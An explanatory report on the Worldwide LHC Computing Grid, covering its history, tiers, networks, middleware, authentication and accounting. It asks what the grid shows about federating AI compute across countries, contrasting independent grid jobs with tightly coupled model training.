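# The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid as a precedent for federated AI compute

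## What the grid is and why it is compared with AI computing

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) is a collaboration of computing centres that stores and processes the data from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator that CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs on the French-Swiss border. Each centre, called a site, belongs to its own university or laboratory and keeps its own rules. The grid exists because the collider would produce far more data than CERN's own computer centre could handle, and because the countries that would have to pay for the extra computers preferred to spend the money at home. That preference makes the grid a possible model for an international AI project whose machines would stay in the countries that pay for them.

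### A collider with no computing budget

CERN had approval to build the LHC from 1995, but the project's budget did not cover computing at CERN. Most of the computing capacity would have to come from elsewhere, according to *Early history of the LHC Computing Grid* by Robertson (2026), the grid's first project leader. CERN (2001) expected to need a thousand times more computing power than it then had, for four detectors that would record over ten million gigabytes a year. *LHC Computing Review* (Bethke, 2001) put the worldwide requirement at about 360,000 PCs of the time.

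CERN's *Building the LHC Computing Environment* (2001) estimated that the hardware for all the main centres would cost about 240 million Swiss francs in total, with roughly a third of the capacity at CERN itself. CERN could not pay for even its own part within the existing budget, and its computing division was due to shrink from 192 people in 1999 to 147 in 2006. So the management asked every institute and funding agency in the LHC programme to contribute.

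Those agencies had their own reasons to like a dispersed system. National funders "prefer to invest locally" because the money then supports education, technology and industry in their own country, according to *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (Barreiro Megino, Bryant and colleagues, 2022). *WLCG, status and plans* (Andreeva, 2025) also puts national strategies and the spread of physicists over hundreds of institutes first, ahead of data volume and the need for resilience. Both accounts were written two decades later by people who work on the computing, but they fit what CERN's management wrote at the time.

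Another reason for distributing the computing was where the physicists would work. At earlier accelerators, physicists did the first analysis on site, and outside centres received the data only after about a year. Knobloch (2013), in *Four Decades of Computing in Subnuclear Physics*, thought it inconceivable that the several thousand members of the LHC experiments would all come to CERN for the first running period.

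### From a paper study to the Higgs boson

The grid's design came out of MONARC, a study by physicists and computing specialists from Europe, Asia and the United States that began reporting in autumn 1998. The team wrote a program that simulated processors, disks and long-distance network links, and gave it the jobs that physicists would submit in a typical year. They ran some sets of jobs twice, once with a single centre at CERN and once with several regional centres. *Models of Networked Analysis at Regional Centres for LHC Experiments* (Aderholz, Amako and colleagues, 2000) reports that both arrangements could do the work with the equipment the team expected to exist in 2005.

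That result matters to anyone who treats the grid as a precedent, because it means technical necessity did not settle the choice. The result is limited, though, because the simulation left out tape robots, which the team thought might be among the most critical parts, and relied on the estimates of its day. By Knobloch's account, the needs at start-up exceeded the original plans by two to three orders of magnitude. MONARC recommended a hierarchy, with CERN at the top and large regional centres below it, for reasons of cost, efficiency and local support for users. Aderholz and colleagues knew this was unproven. Their survey of earlier experiments found few successes in distributed analysis, mainly in small collaborations, and they blamed the lack of success on poor support at the remote sites.

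At a conference in Padua in 2000, physicists settled on regional centres managed as a grid. They took no formal decision; Robertson recalled that it "just seemed like the right way to go". CERN's member states, voting in its Council, approved the first phase at an extraordinary meeting on 20 September 2001. A first service opened in September 2003 with 13 centres, from Taiwan to Fermilab near Chicago, and the grid passed a hundred sites in March 2005, as *World's Largest Computing Grid Surpasses 100 Sites* (2005) records. From 2004 the experiments and sites ran increasingly large rehearsals with simulated data to find out which parts of the system worked at the scale they would need and which needed more development.

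The first full year of collisions was 2010. Six months into data-taking, the grid had more than 140 sites on five continents and ran over a million jobs a day on about 150,000 processor cores, according to *First Experiences with LHC Grid Computing and Distributed Analysis* (Fisk, 2010). CERN supplied roughly a fifth of the processing, well under the third its management had tentatively planned. Physicists used the grid to discover the Higgs boson, the particle the collider's builders most wanted to find, and announced the result on 4 July 2012.

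CERN hosted a celebration of the grid's 20th anniversary on 8 December 2025. The event's title, CERN's *WLCG @ 20 Anniversary* (2025), dates the grid from 2005, while CERN's *Worldwide LHC Computing Grid* puts the launch in 2002. The countries involved had about nine years between the Council's vote to approve the grid and a full year of real data.

### How big the grid is now

The grid has more than 170 computing centres in over 40 countries, with over a million processor cores and two exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), according to the WLCG collaboration's public site, *Worldwide LHC Computing Grid*. According to CERN's *The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG)*, the system runs over two million tasks a day for more than 12,000 physicists, and CERN provides about 20 per cent of the resources.

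Other official counts are lower. In June 2026, Litmaath (2026), a member of the operations team at CERN, gave the number as "140+" in *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC*. The counts differ partly because they date from different times. CERN already had the "over 170" figure online, in the same words, in April 2024, and the membership has changed since. An introductory talk (CERN, 2024) listed over 160 centres, 16 of them large, including two in Russia. A year later, the same talk listed over 140, with only one large centre in Russia.

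The rest of the difference probably comes from what people count. The later version of *A short introduction to the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid* (Litmaath, 2025) counts 15 large centres (the Tier-0 at CERN and 14 national Tier-1 centres) and more than 130 smaller Tier-2 sites. It leaves out tens of departmental clusters, known as Tier-3, because they fall outside the grid's policies. The Tier-2 sites form 60-odd "federations", so counting federations instead of individual Tier-2 sites would give a total of about 75. The figure of 170 comes with no such breakdown and may include Tier-3 clusters or sites that have since left the grid. For comparison, the safest estimate is about 150 sites, give or take 20.

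Storage totals vary in much the same way. *Grid Computing for LHC*, from CIEMAT, a Spanish research centre that takes part in the grid, lists about 1.4 exabytes of disk and about 2.9 exabytes of tape separately. CERN's page gives a total of 1.5 exabytes, which seems to include only disk.

### The AI terms

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To run the model, a person needs only a copy of the weights and suitable hardware.

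Training means finding good values for the weights. The computer shows the model a batch of examples, measures how wrong its output is, and works out for each weight which way, and how strongly, a small change would affect the error. That list of directions, one number per weight, is the gradient. In the simplest method the update is

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

and then the next batch begins. When many processors share the work, each computes a gradient on its own slice of the batch and they average the results before anyone updates. Two features of this procedure come up again and again in any discussion of distance. The gradient is as long as the list of weights, so there is a lot to send, and every step starts from the weights that the step before it produced.

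Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple operations at once. This suited them to drawing images and later to AI. Developers join thousands of them by very fast links into a tightly coupled cluster so they can work on one calculation in step. The LHC experiments wrote their software for ordinary processors, and Barreiro Megino and colleagues described the move to GPUs as still under way in 2022.

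In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns from a very large body of text or other data. Reinforcement learning commonly comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore alternates between producing attempts and updating weights.

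Inference means using a trained model to produce output without changing its weights. A chatbot uses inference to answer a question, and a model uses it to attempt a reinforcement learning task. Evaluation means running a model on set tests to find out what it can do or whether it behaves dangerously. It is mostly inference plus scoring, and one test question seldom depends on the answer to another.

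### What "federated" can mean

Federated compute, in the broadest sense, is a set of computers that different organizations own and run but use under common arrangements. Three quite different kinds of system fit that definition.

With pooled access, users get time on several independently run machines and use each one separately. A research team might win hours on a computer in Finland and another in Italy. It would then log in to each one, copy its data there and run separate programs. The owners have to agree on very little besides who gets time.

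A common job system, such as the WLCG's, goes further. One layer of software takes in many independent jobs, which exchange nothing with each other while they run, and sends each to whichever site suits it. Litmaath defines a grid as giving "selected user communities uniform access to distributed resources with independent administrations", and compares it to the power grid, where nobody needs to know which station made the electricity. The sites need shared software (middleware) and a way to trust each other's users. If one site fails, the system can rerun that site's jobs at another.

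In a single run across sites, the sites train one model together and exchange updates during training. They must all be available at the same time, the links between them must carry the updates, and a slow or absent site affects all the others. The agreement between owners must also cover much more, because each owner relies on the others from hour to hour.

Federated learning is different again, despite the name. Its purpose is to keep data in place. For example, several hospitals might train one model on patient records that may not leave the building, and share only the model updates. A single training run across sites can use similar mathematics, but its purpose may simply be to combine machines, and every site might hold a copy of the same public text. Federated learning can also be done on phones, without any large computers.

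Readers can't tell from the word "federated" which of these is on offer, and people in grid computing use it in still more ways. EGI (2026), a European organisation that links hundreds of research computing centres, uses "federated infrastructure" for a common job system that had over 150,000 users in 2025. Litmaath uses "federation" for a group of Tier-2 sites, but also for the whole WLCG, which combines the European, American and Nordic grids. His June 2026 talk refers to "federated identities", logins that one institution issues and others accept. In the MONARC study, the "federated database" was a collection of files spread over many servers. None of these involves one calculation spread across sites, so a government that promises "federated AI compute" and cites CERN as proof that it works may be citing evidence for something else.

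### The collider or the grid

CERN's collider had to be built in one place because its beams circulate in a single ring, so member states pay for a machine that most of them do not host. The computing is distributed, with about four-fifths of it outside CERN. A call for a "CERN for AI", some kind of joint international AI laboratory, can therefore mean either a central machine that everyone pays for or national machines under a common arrangement. Which model fits depends on whether an AI training cluster is more like the collider or the computing grid.

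Physicists could spread the computing across many sites because each collision is statistically independent of the others. Barreiro Megino and colleagues explain that a single processor core with a few gigabytes of memory can process a collision in seconds, and that the results can be combined at the end. Doubling the cores roughly doubles the number of collisions processed, wherever the extra cores are. WLCG (2023) calls the work "embarrassingly parallel" and says particle physics has little need for high-performance computing as such, meaning machines built to run one large calculation across many linked processors.

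Ordinary pre-training fails that test because a site cannot compute the gradient for step 1,001 until it has the weights from step 1,000, which depend on results from every other processor. In this respect, a training cluster is much closer to the collider than to the grid. Evaluation and much inference are closer to the grid, since a thousand test questions can go to a thousand machines and the answers can come back in any order. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between pre-training and evaluation.

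The comparison with the collider is also imperfect, because a cluster doesn't physically have to be in one building. It consists of thousands of near-identical chips that a country can buy and install anywhere, but the chips must exchange gradients during training. If engineers can cut that traffic enough, they can split the cluster between sites, which they can't do with the collider's ring of magnets. The technical question is how much the sites must exchange, and how often, to train a model as good as one trained in a single building.

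Tightly coupled machines can also run independent jobs well, which matters when countries decide what to buy. WLCG has used supercomputers for decades, and the Nordic countries meet part of their commitment to the grid with time on them. But a hundred ordinary grid sites combined cannot pre-train a large model by the usual method. A country that installs a tightly coupled AI cluster at home can use it alone for training and still lend it to a common job system for evaluation or inference. If it installs loosely connected machines instead, it could not do the training.

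## How collision data move through the tiers

The grid's tiers have different duties, which are easiest to understand by following one recorded collision from the detector to a physicist's result. The LHC stopped running on 29 June 2026 and, according to CERN (2026), will not restart until 2030, but thousands of physicists are still analysing the data it produced before the shutdown.

### From the detector to Tier-0

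Inside the LHC, bunches of about 100 billion protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and a few dozen protons collide at each crossing. Physicists call everything a detector registers from one crossing an event. *Computing Infrastructures for Research & the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid* (Groep, 2025), a lecture by a computing specialist at the Dutch physics institute Nikhef, shows an event recorded on 3 June 2015 by ATLAS, one of the collider's two general-purpose detectors (the other is CMS). A busy event of this kind contains about 30 overlapping collisions and takes up 1.6 megabytes.

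The experiments discard nearly all events immediately. A trigger system selects the few to keep, first with custom electronics and then with software on computers beside the detector. Barreiro Megino and colleagues put the number kept at roughly 1,000 a second, Groep at 600, and Martelli (2026), in *CERN computing evolving for HL-LHC*, at 100. These figures probably describe different operating periods. At 600 a second, the trigger keeps about one event in 67,000.

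By Groep's figures, the detector produces about 60 terabytes a second, even after compression, and the trigger, which runs on machines beside the detector, cuts that to about one gigabyte a second. Sending the full stream to the Tier-1 centres would take more than 170 times the combined capacity of their current links from CERN. The countries could share out the computing only because the trigger had already cut the data by a factor of about 60,000.

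An event that survives goes to the Tier-0 at CERN, which since 2024 has consisted of two buildings about five kilometres apart, one in Switzerland and one in France. Staff there archive the raw event on tape, check data quality and run the first reconstruction. The raw event is a record of signals from the detector's sensors. Reconstruction software searches this record for the patterns that particles leave, then calculates each particle's energy and momentum. Accurate reconstruction requires up-to-date measurements of how the detector's parts are aligned and how they respond, so calibration comes first.

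The Tier-0 then sends raw and reconstructed data to the Tier-1s. When the collider is off, it also helps to reprocess older data.

### Second copies, simulation and a result

The Tier-1s provide round-the-clock support and together hold a second copy of the raw data, with each keeping a share. DESY, a German research centre, describes one route the data can take, from tape at CERN to the Tier-1 in Karlsruhe and then to DESY's own Tier-2, split between Hamburg and Zeuthen, near Berlin.

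Tier-1s also repeat the reconstruction. Physicists improve their software and calibrations for years after a run, and each time they may want to reprocess every event from the raw data. That is one reason to guard the raw data carefully, since the collider cannot produce the same event twice. The second copy has usually been on tape, but Litmaath mentions two centres, in South Korea and Romania, that keep theirs on disk.

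WLCG lists 15 Tier-1s and around 150 Tier-2s. There were 14 Tier-1s in early 2025, and the Polytechnic University of Bucharest had joined them by June 2026. *LHCOPN update* (Martelli, 2025) reports that Serbia is preparing another. Few Tier-1s serve all four main experiments. When CIEMAT counted 13 Tier-1s, nine served ATLAS, eight served LHCb and seven served CMS.

Tier-2s are mostly at universities and scientific institutes. They hold working copies of data for analysis, and they were already the largest source of simulated events in 2010. Physicists need simulation because the recorded data alone can't tell them which processes produced the events they see. Making a simulated event takes four steps:

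1. Generation: a program uses particle theory to work out which particles come out of a collision, and with what momentum.
2. Simulation: another program tracks those particles through a model of the detector's material.
3. Digitization: the software calculates how the sensors and electronics would respond, and adds the other collisions from the same crossing.
4. Reconstruction: the same software that handles real events handles this one.

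After the third step, a simulated event has the same format as a recorded one. Tier-2s send the finished events to Tier-1s for storage.

Suppose a physicist is looking for Higgs bosons that decay into four muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. *HL-LHC network challenges* (Grancher and Martelli, 2025) reports that the LHC produced a few of these a day. The physicist writes a program that picks out events with four suitable muons and submits it to the grid. Software then packages the program, finds sites that hold the right data, splits the work into jobs and returns the results. The physicist compares the number of recorded events that passed with the number simulation predicts from known processes. An excess too large to be chance is evidence of something else, such as the Higgs boson.

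The last steps often happen on a Tier-3 machine, which may be no more than a single PC.

### From a hierarchy to a mesh

In the original plan, data flowed down a tree from CERN to the Tier-1s and from each Tier-1 to the Tier-2s below it, and each level had its own kinds of work. The experiments copied data to chosen sites in advance and sent jobs to wherever the data were. In 2010 Fisk could already see that this filled a lot of disk space with copies that few people used.

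Some experiments had begun to depart from the tree structure by then. CMS let any Tier-1 send data to any Tier-2, and Tier-2s were starting to exchange data among themselves. ALICE, which studies collisions of heavy nuclei, let a program read from the nearest available copy of the data.

By 2022 the tree had become what Barreiro Megino and colleagues describe as a highly connected worldwide mesh. Tier-2s could run the full range of ATLAS and CMS work, including reconstruction. The CMS and ATLAS teams credit both better networks and better uptime and performance at the sites. Crediting the sites too seems right, because CMS opened up its transfers when the links from CERN to the Tier-1s still ran at 10 gigabits per second (Gbps). The combined capacity of those links grew roughly 23-fold, from about 120 Gbps in 2010 to 2,780 Gbps in October 2025. Faster links made it practical to move data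 to free processors on a scale that the experiments could not have managed in 2010.

The tiers still have different responsibilities for storing data. Litmaath insists that all long-term copies must stay at the Tier-0 and the Tier-1s, even if commercial clouds hold extra copies to speed up the work. Grancher and Martelli describe the Tier-2s' storage as "data caches". A Tier-2 that loses a file can fetch another copy, but if a Tier-1 loses its share of the raw data, only one permanent copy of that share remains.

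### The two networks

Two private networks carry most of this traffic. The LHC Optical Private Network (LHCOPN) joins CERN to the Tier-1s. *WLCG networking* (Martelli, 2024) explains that every Tier-1 must have a direct link to CERN. Only addresses that the sites have declared in advance can exchange data over the LHCOPN, so a site can connect it directly to its storage, bypassing the slower campus firewall.

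The links differ a good deal in speed. The Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, the British Tier-1, had 200 Gbps in 2024. Italy's Tier-1 has four 100 Gbps channels, and engineers can raise each to 400 Gbps. Canada's main link, from Montreal to Amsterdam, went from 100 to 400 Gbps on 7 January 2026, as Klinger (2026) recorded in *LHCOPN 100g to 400G cutover*. The Romanian centre planned to start with 100 Gbps.

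Most of this capacity is idle most of the time. The network carried about 698 petabytes in the year to October 2025, an average of 177 Gbps, or about 6 per cent of total link capacity. Traffic peaked at 955 Gbps, about a third of capacity. CERN's *LHCOPN long term traffic statistics* give an average of 13 Gbps and a peak of 33 Gbps for the year to October 2010, though these count only traffic from CERN to the Tier-1s and the later figures may include other traffic. The spare capacity is deliberate. When Grancher and Martelli estimate future needs, they double the expected average to allow for bursts and double it again for safety.

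The second network, the LHC Open Network Environment (LHCONE), joins Tier-1s and Tier-2s to each other. It is an overlay, a separate set of routes on top of the networks that universities and laboratories already share, so it has no cables of its own. In 2025 it ran across 32 research networks and connected about 110 sites. Other physics experiments also use it. The 2025 map in *LHCONE L3VPN updates* uses five line widths to show link capacity, from under 100 Gbps to 800 Gbps.

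An overlay network such as LHCONE adds no bandwidth, so its value lies in trust. British sites had seen little reason to join because their national network was good. Then they noticed that transfers from CERN were arriving at about a tenth of the expected speed. Doidge (2026), in *LHCONE NEWS for GridPP55*, reports that the cause was CERN's firewall, which was inspecting traffic to sites outside LHCONE; the links themselves were fast enough. CERN's engineers made temporary exceptions, and Britain's large Tier-2s aim to join by about the end of 2026.

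LHCONE is also the backup route when an LHCOPN link fails. During the first half of a large rehearsal in 2024, the British Tier-1 had no direct link because an undersea cable had been cut, and CERN's *LHCOPN update* (2024) reports that the switch to LHCONE worked well. But rerouted traffic shares cables with the country's other research traffic, and as the direct links grow towards a terabit (1,000 Gbps), the operators of national research networks worry about how a failure would affect their other users.

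They have reason to plan ahead, since the rebuilt collider should produce about ten times as much data. Martelli's 2026 talk lists the speeds each kind of site will need, in Gbps, for the rehearsals and then for full operation:

| Kind of site | 2024 rehearsal | 2027 rehearsal | 2033 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Tier-2 | 10 | 20 | 40 or more |
| Ordinary Tier-2 | 40 | 100 | 200–400 |
| Large Tier-2 | 100 | 200 | 800–1,200 |
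| Tier-1 | 200 | 400 | 800 or more, over several links |

These figures are targets, and they have changed. A year earlier, Grancher and Martelli wanted a major Tier-1 to have 1,000 Gbps to CERN and another 1,000 Gbps to the Tier-2s. In the 2024 rehearsal, the research networks had spare capacity, and the bottlenecks that appeared were inside some of the sites.

### Why the work divides

The grid can use such different sites because each event is independent of the others. A job might process 2,000 raw events, about 3.2 gigabytes, and would occupy one core for about five and a half hours at ten seconds per event. Every job also reads the experiment's software and calibration data, but none changes what the others read.

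If a machine fails partway through a job, the experiment loses at most those few hours of work. The raw events are still in storage, so the job can be rerun, and no other job has to stop or repeat work.

Slow sites also do limited damage when jobs are independent. In late spring 2010 ATLAS reprocessed all the data it had so far, splitting the work among ten Tier-1s. The fastest finished in 3 days, the second slowest in a week, and the slowest in 12 days. The other nine were free for other work while the last one finished, but anyone who needed the complete set had to wait for it.

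Because its jobs were independent, the grid could start with fairly unreliable sites. Fisk reports that when monitoring began in 2006, even the best eight sites were ready only about 85 per cent of the time on average, and it took four years to reach the high nineties. With independent jobs, the grid lost roughly 15 per cent of those sites' capacity. If the sites failed independently, a calculation that needed all eight at once could have run only about 27 per cent of the time (0.85⁸).

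This advantage can be lost at supercomputer centres that allocate a large block of machines for a single request. Barreiro Megino and colleagues describe filling such a block with many small jobs, one of them a simulation that runs much longer than the rest. The experiment is then charged for idle processors until the last job ends, even though the jobs are independent.

### How much data a core needs

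Groep's figures make it possible to estimate the network that a site needs for reconstruction. An event has 1.6 megabytes of raw data and takes about 10 seconds of computing on one core. A byte is eight bits, so:

1.6 megabytes × 8 ÷ 10 seconds = 1.28 megabits per second for one core

10,000 cores × 1.28 megabits per second = 12.8 Gbps

Those 10,000 cores would process 1,000 events a second, about the rate at which Barreiro Megino and colleagues say a detector records them. One 100 Gbps link could supply raw data to about 78,000 cores, nearly twice as many as Spain contributes to the whole grid. All of this traffic runs between storage and cores. Unlike in model training, the cores don't exchange data with each other.

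The event size is consistent with the rest of the lecture, since 600 events a second at 1.6 megabytes each comes to 0.96 gigabytes a second, close to the one gigabyte a second that Groep gives for the trigger's output. The ten-second processing time is less certain because it dates from 2015 software and an event with about 30 collisions, and by the collider's last run there were around 60 in each crossing. Busier events take longer to process, which lowers the data rate per core unless event size grows in proportion. Faster processors raise the rate, and one that processed an event in one second would need ten times as much data per second.

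The sum also leaves out the bandwidth needed to send results. For the rebuilt collider, Grancher and Martelli expect ATLAS and CMS each to send out about 400 Gbps of raw data and another 100 Gbps of reconstructed data. If the same proportion held here, the 10,000 cores would need about 16 Gbps. That is still an average, and a site will temporarily need more when thousands of jobs start at once.

Analysis by individual physicists needs far more data per second than reconstruction does, because the program does little with each event before it reads the next. CIEMAT lists a compact format of about one kilobyte per event as a goal for the 2030s. If a core could check 10,000 such events a second, it would read 80 megabits per second, over 60 times the rate for reconstruction, and 10,000 cores would need 800 Gbps. Few sites could bring that in from outside, so it makes sense to keep the data next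 to the processors. Sites already buy equipment with this in mind. The typical grid machine Groep describes has 64 to 128 cores and two 25 Gbps connections, which provide at least 300 times the bandwidth those cores need for reconstruction.

Analysis traffic is also hard to predict. The trigger sets the flow from CERN to the Tier-1s, so planners know roughly what to expect, but the flow to the Tier-2s depends on which data physicists want to study that week. Some of their programs also read small pieces scattered through a file. Over a long-distance link, each read can add a round-trip delay that more bandwidth doesn't shorten.

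Simulation needs the least input data. Generation starts from theory and requires almost none, but digitization needs data on the other collisions in the same crossing. CMS jobs on American supercomputers usually read those data over the network from Fermilab. Because simulation needs so little input, ATLAS has mostly sent it to supercomputers, whose processors often have poor connections to outside networks. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center restricts its network so strictly that LHC experiments can run only generation and simulation there, so the Spanish physicists who use it have to do their reconstruction and analysis elsewhere.

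## The shared software and the trust between sites

Even an independent job needs a site that is willing to run it and has the right software and data. The grid's middleware handles identity, job submission, data transfer and accounting.

### One job and what can go wrong with it

Suppose the physicist looking for four-muon events works on ATLAS. She proves her identity with a digital credential and submits her program to PanDA, the experiment's workload system. PanDA can split a task into up to ten thousand jobs. It matches each job to a site based on where the data are, what the job needs and how urgent it is. ATLAS uses more than 250 computing centres, including supercomputers and clouds, according to *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024).

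A pilot, a small program that the experiment sends to hold a place, waits in the site's queue instead of the job itself. *High-Throughput Computing on High-Performance Platforms* (2017) explains that once a pilot starts on a machine, it requests a job from PanDA's central server, starts a process to monitor the job and runs it. PanDA gives jobs only to pilots that have started properly, so a machine that can't start a pilot never receives a job. CMS has a similar system. When its pilots are delayed in a supercomputer's queue, the jobs that prompted them have often run elsewhere by the time the pilots start, so the pilots take other jobs.

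The pilot gets the experiment's software from the CernVM File System (CVMFS), a read-only file system that sites reach over the network. CVMFS fetches a file when a program first opens it and keeps a copy in a local cache. If one CVMFS server fails, the site can get identical files from another. The physicist's program runs in a container, a package that supplies the operating-system environment the program needs. The container also limits the harm a faulty program can do to other people's jobs.

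Two more systems manage the data. Rucio, which ATLAS developed and CMS also uses, records where each file is and selects what to copy or delete. The File Transfer Service (FTS) does the copying, retries transfers that fail, and limits how many run at once to avoid overloading a site's storage. For ATLAS alone, Rucio handled an average of 1.5 million file transfers a day in 2022. When a disk fills up, Rucio deletes the temporary copies that have gone unused the longest. By 2024, ATLAS had lost only one file of raw data. *Use of HPC in CMS* (Spiga, 2026) explains that a CMS job that can't read from its nearest storage site can read from another over the network.

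Jobs still fail, and PanDA then has to determine whether the site or the program is at fault. It keeps a catalogue of known errors, with a rule for how many times to retry after each one. If the site is at fault, PanDA can send the job to another site that has the data. It stops a job whose program is faulty, since retrying it would only waste processor time.

*Standardizing HPC-resource adaptation for HEP workflows* (Lindén, Sciacca and Sliusar, 2026) describes how ATLAS jobs filled a terabyte of disk on a Finnish supercomputer in a day. With no free space, the pilots did not start any work, but the gateway that had let them in recorded each one as a success, so the problem could be found only in PanDA's own records.

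All this recovery relies on central services, so the grid is less distributed than it looks on a map. ATLAS has a single Rucio installation, at CERN. Pérez-Calero Yzquierdo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2024), in *HPC resources for CMS offline computing*, tested how far CMS could expand its pool of about 400,000 cores. They ran about 800,000 jobs at once, four times the usual number, before the server that tracks every machine's status fell behind. Beyond that point, processors sat idle even though there was work for them.

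### Why a site runs a stranger's code

The physicist's program may run in a country where the administrators have never met her. They need to know who she is and whether she belongs to the experiment, and they get these two facts from different sources.

Her identity has traditionally come from an X.509 certificate, an electronic identity document that a certificate authority signs. A site can't investigate every authority, so it relies on the Interoperable Global Trust Federation (IGTF), which has three regional policy bodies, one for the Americas, one for Asia-Pacific, and one for Europe, the Middle East and Africa (IGTF, 2026). Under its charter (IGTF, 2009), the federation makes sure that the authorities it accredits meet common guidelines, but it issues no identities itself. A site that installs the federation's published list of accredited authorities can accept certificates from all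 of them. The list needs regular upkeep. In the version of 18 May 2026, IGTF added a new British hierarchy of authorities and withdrew a Greek and a Croatian authority that were about to expire.

Commercial cloud providers use certificate authorities that are not on the list. In 2022 Barreiro Megino and colleagues reported that grid services therefore didn't trust the clouds' certificates, and that the workarounds slowed transfers. Litmaath still listed this as a problem in June 2026.

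Each experiment confirms who its members are. *CMS Token Transition* (Bockelman, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how CMS does this. A registry collects names and roles from CERN's personnel database and group lists, and every three hours a script updates the service that issues credentials with any changes, so no site has to keep its own list of several thousand physicists.

Pilots make the site depend even more on the experiment. When a CMS pilot arrives with one of the newer credentials, the site's gateway checks it against a list of approved clients, which are CMS's own submission servers. The pilot fetches the physicist's program after that check. So the site mostly relies on CMS to know whose code is running, and on the container to confine that code.

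WLCG also has common security policies and a team that coordinates the response to break-ins. In *WLCG Security*, Luna (2025), the grid's security officer, thought some of the policies were probably out of date. None of this depends on commercial contracts. In *HEP computing collaborations for the challenges of the next decade*, Campana, Marshall and colleagues (2022) credit a network of trust that lets members decide by consensus.

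That trust might be harder for an AI project to copy. Litmaath lists governments and hospitals as possible users of grids but warns about sensitive data. The weights of a valuable AI model raise the same problem, because running the program in a container protects the site but doesn't stop people at the site from accessing the weights.

### From certificates to tokens

The grid is now replacing users' certificates with tokens, which ordinary web services already use. Certificates never became common in industry and are increasingly difficult to support, according to *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (2025). A certificate identifies the user, and the site decides what she may do. A token comes from the experiment and allows whoever presents it to perform a particular operation, such as reading a certain set of files. The site can check a token without contacting the service that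 issued it, which matters when there are millions of tokens.

A token should allow as little as possible for as short a time as possible, because a thief could use a stolen one. But limiting tokens this way means issuing more of them. CMS moved about 900,000 files a day in 2024, and its set-up needs seven tokens per transfer. Separate tokens for every file would mean more than six million a day, or about 70 a second. Bockelman and colleagues expect to need only about 50,000 a day if each token covers a whole dataset and lasts an hour.

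Litmaath (2024) reported that ATLAS uses tokens that cover one file and last several days, while CMS uses tokens that cover a dataset and last several hours. A stolen ATLAS token would expose less data than a stolen CMS token, but for longer.

Short lifetimes also make the issuing service more critical. With credentials that last a week, CMS could tolerate outages of up to a few days a year. With one-hour tokens, the service must be available 99.7 per cent of the time, which allows about 26 hours of downtime a year.

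WLCG set up a working group on the subject in 2017 and chose its token-issuing software in 2019. Fermilab has used tokens for all the grid jobs it starts since early 2023. By June 2026 tokens were used for a large part of FTS traffic, but tape transfers, the jobs themselves and users' own work had not yet switched. Litmaath's target for freeing users from certificates is 2028, eleven years after the working group began, though servers will probably keep using them. CMS plans to give jobs both a token and a certificate, so that a job can use the certificate if a transfer with the token fails.

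### Several grids and no single package

The change is slow partly because the grid never had one software package. In the early years, most European sites ran gLite, which came from a CERN-led project called EGEE. Nordic sites had their own middleware, ARC, and American sites used software from the Open Science Grid. WLCG connected these grids without replacing any of them.

It did so by agreeing on interfaces. Campana and colleagues report that a site now generally accepts jobs through one of two gateways, ARC or HTCondor, and provides data through either of two protocols. Sites have retired gLite's own gateway. Each site chooses what it runs behind these interfaces, and the experiments handle the remaining differences. CMS, for example, keeps a separate client program for each gateway on its submission servers.

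The drawback is that developers have to make many changes twice. CMS was using tokens at every HTCondor gateway by the end of 2023, but a fault in the program that submits jobs to ARC delayed the rest. Two and a half years later, that work was still in progress.

Home-made software also becomes harder to maintain over time. When the grid began, no commercial software could do the job, so physicists wrote much of their own. By 2022 they were practically the only users of gridFTP, their main file-transfer protocol, and were replacing it with HTTP, the protocol used by the web. Campana and colleagues complain that funders have never supported software engineers systematically, and call this untenable. They have an interest in saying so, but the long move to tokens suggests they are right about how much work is involved.

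### How sites get credit for unlike machines

When a job ends, the site's gateway reports the processor time it used. Time alone would be a poor measure, since an hour on a new processor is worth more than an hour on an old one. Cost would be no better, because every country buys and runs its computers differently. Giordano, Barbet and colleagues (2023), in *HEPScore*, explain that WLCG therefore counts work delivered:

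credit = processor time used × the site's benchmark score

The site's score is an average over its servers. Suppose a site has 300 old servers that score 10 per core and 100 new ones that score 20, all with the same number of cores. Its average is 12.5, so it gets 12,500 units of credit when an experiment uses 1,000 core-hours there. If those jobs all ran on the new servers, the site delivered 20,000. Such errors should shrink over many jobs, as long as the experiments use old and new servers in proportion to their numbers.

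From 2009 the benchmark was a selection of tests from a 2006 industry suite. It predicted the speed of physicists' programs less well as those programs changed, and the suite's makers stopped supporting it. In April 2023 WLCG released HEPScore23, which runs seven real physics programs, two each from ATLAS and CMS and one each from ALICE, LHCb and the Japanese experiment Belle II. A full run takes about three and a half hours on the reference server, and repeat runs agree to within 1 per cent. The designers left out analysis programs because these depend too much on reading data to measure a processor reliably.

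The seven programs count equally, so ATLAS and CMS together determine four-sevenths of the score. Older servers tend to score lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, and newer servers higher. WLCG let sites keep the old scores for machines they already had, so the switch did not immediately reduce any site's credit.

Each month WLCG sends the totals to the funding agencies, which can compare them with each country's pledge. Sites benchmark their own machines and report the scores, so ATLAS also runs the benchmark through the grid to check them, as *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite* (2025) describes.

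The system doesn't yet cover GPUs. Barreiro Megino and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the experiments had no experience of accounting for GPU use and no way to pledge GPUs. In June 2026 GPU support for the benchmark was still under construction, and WLCG was preparing new accounting software to handle other kinds of hardware. An AI federation could also test machines with its users' own programs, but it would need new tests. Scoring servers one at a time wouldn't measure the links between them, which matter a great deal in training.

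### Where supercomputers don't fit

In 2019 CMS listed what it needs from a supercomputer: CVMFS, software to run containers, and a network route to at least CERN and Fermilab. It also strongly prefers a gateway for incoming jobs. An ordinary grid site has all of these, but many supercomputer centres expect users to log in by hand.

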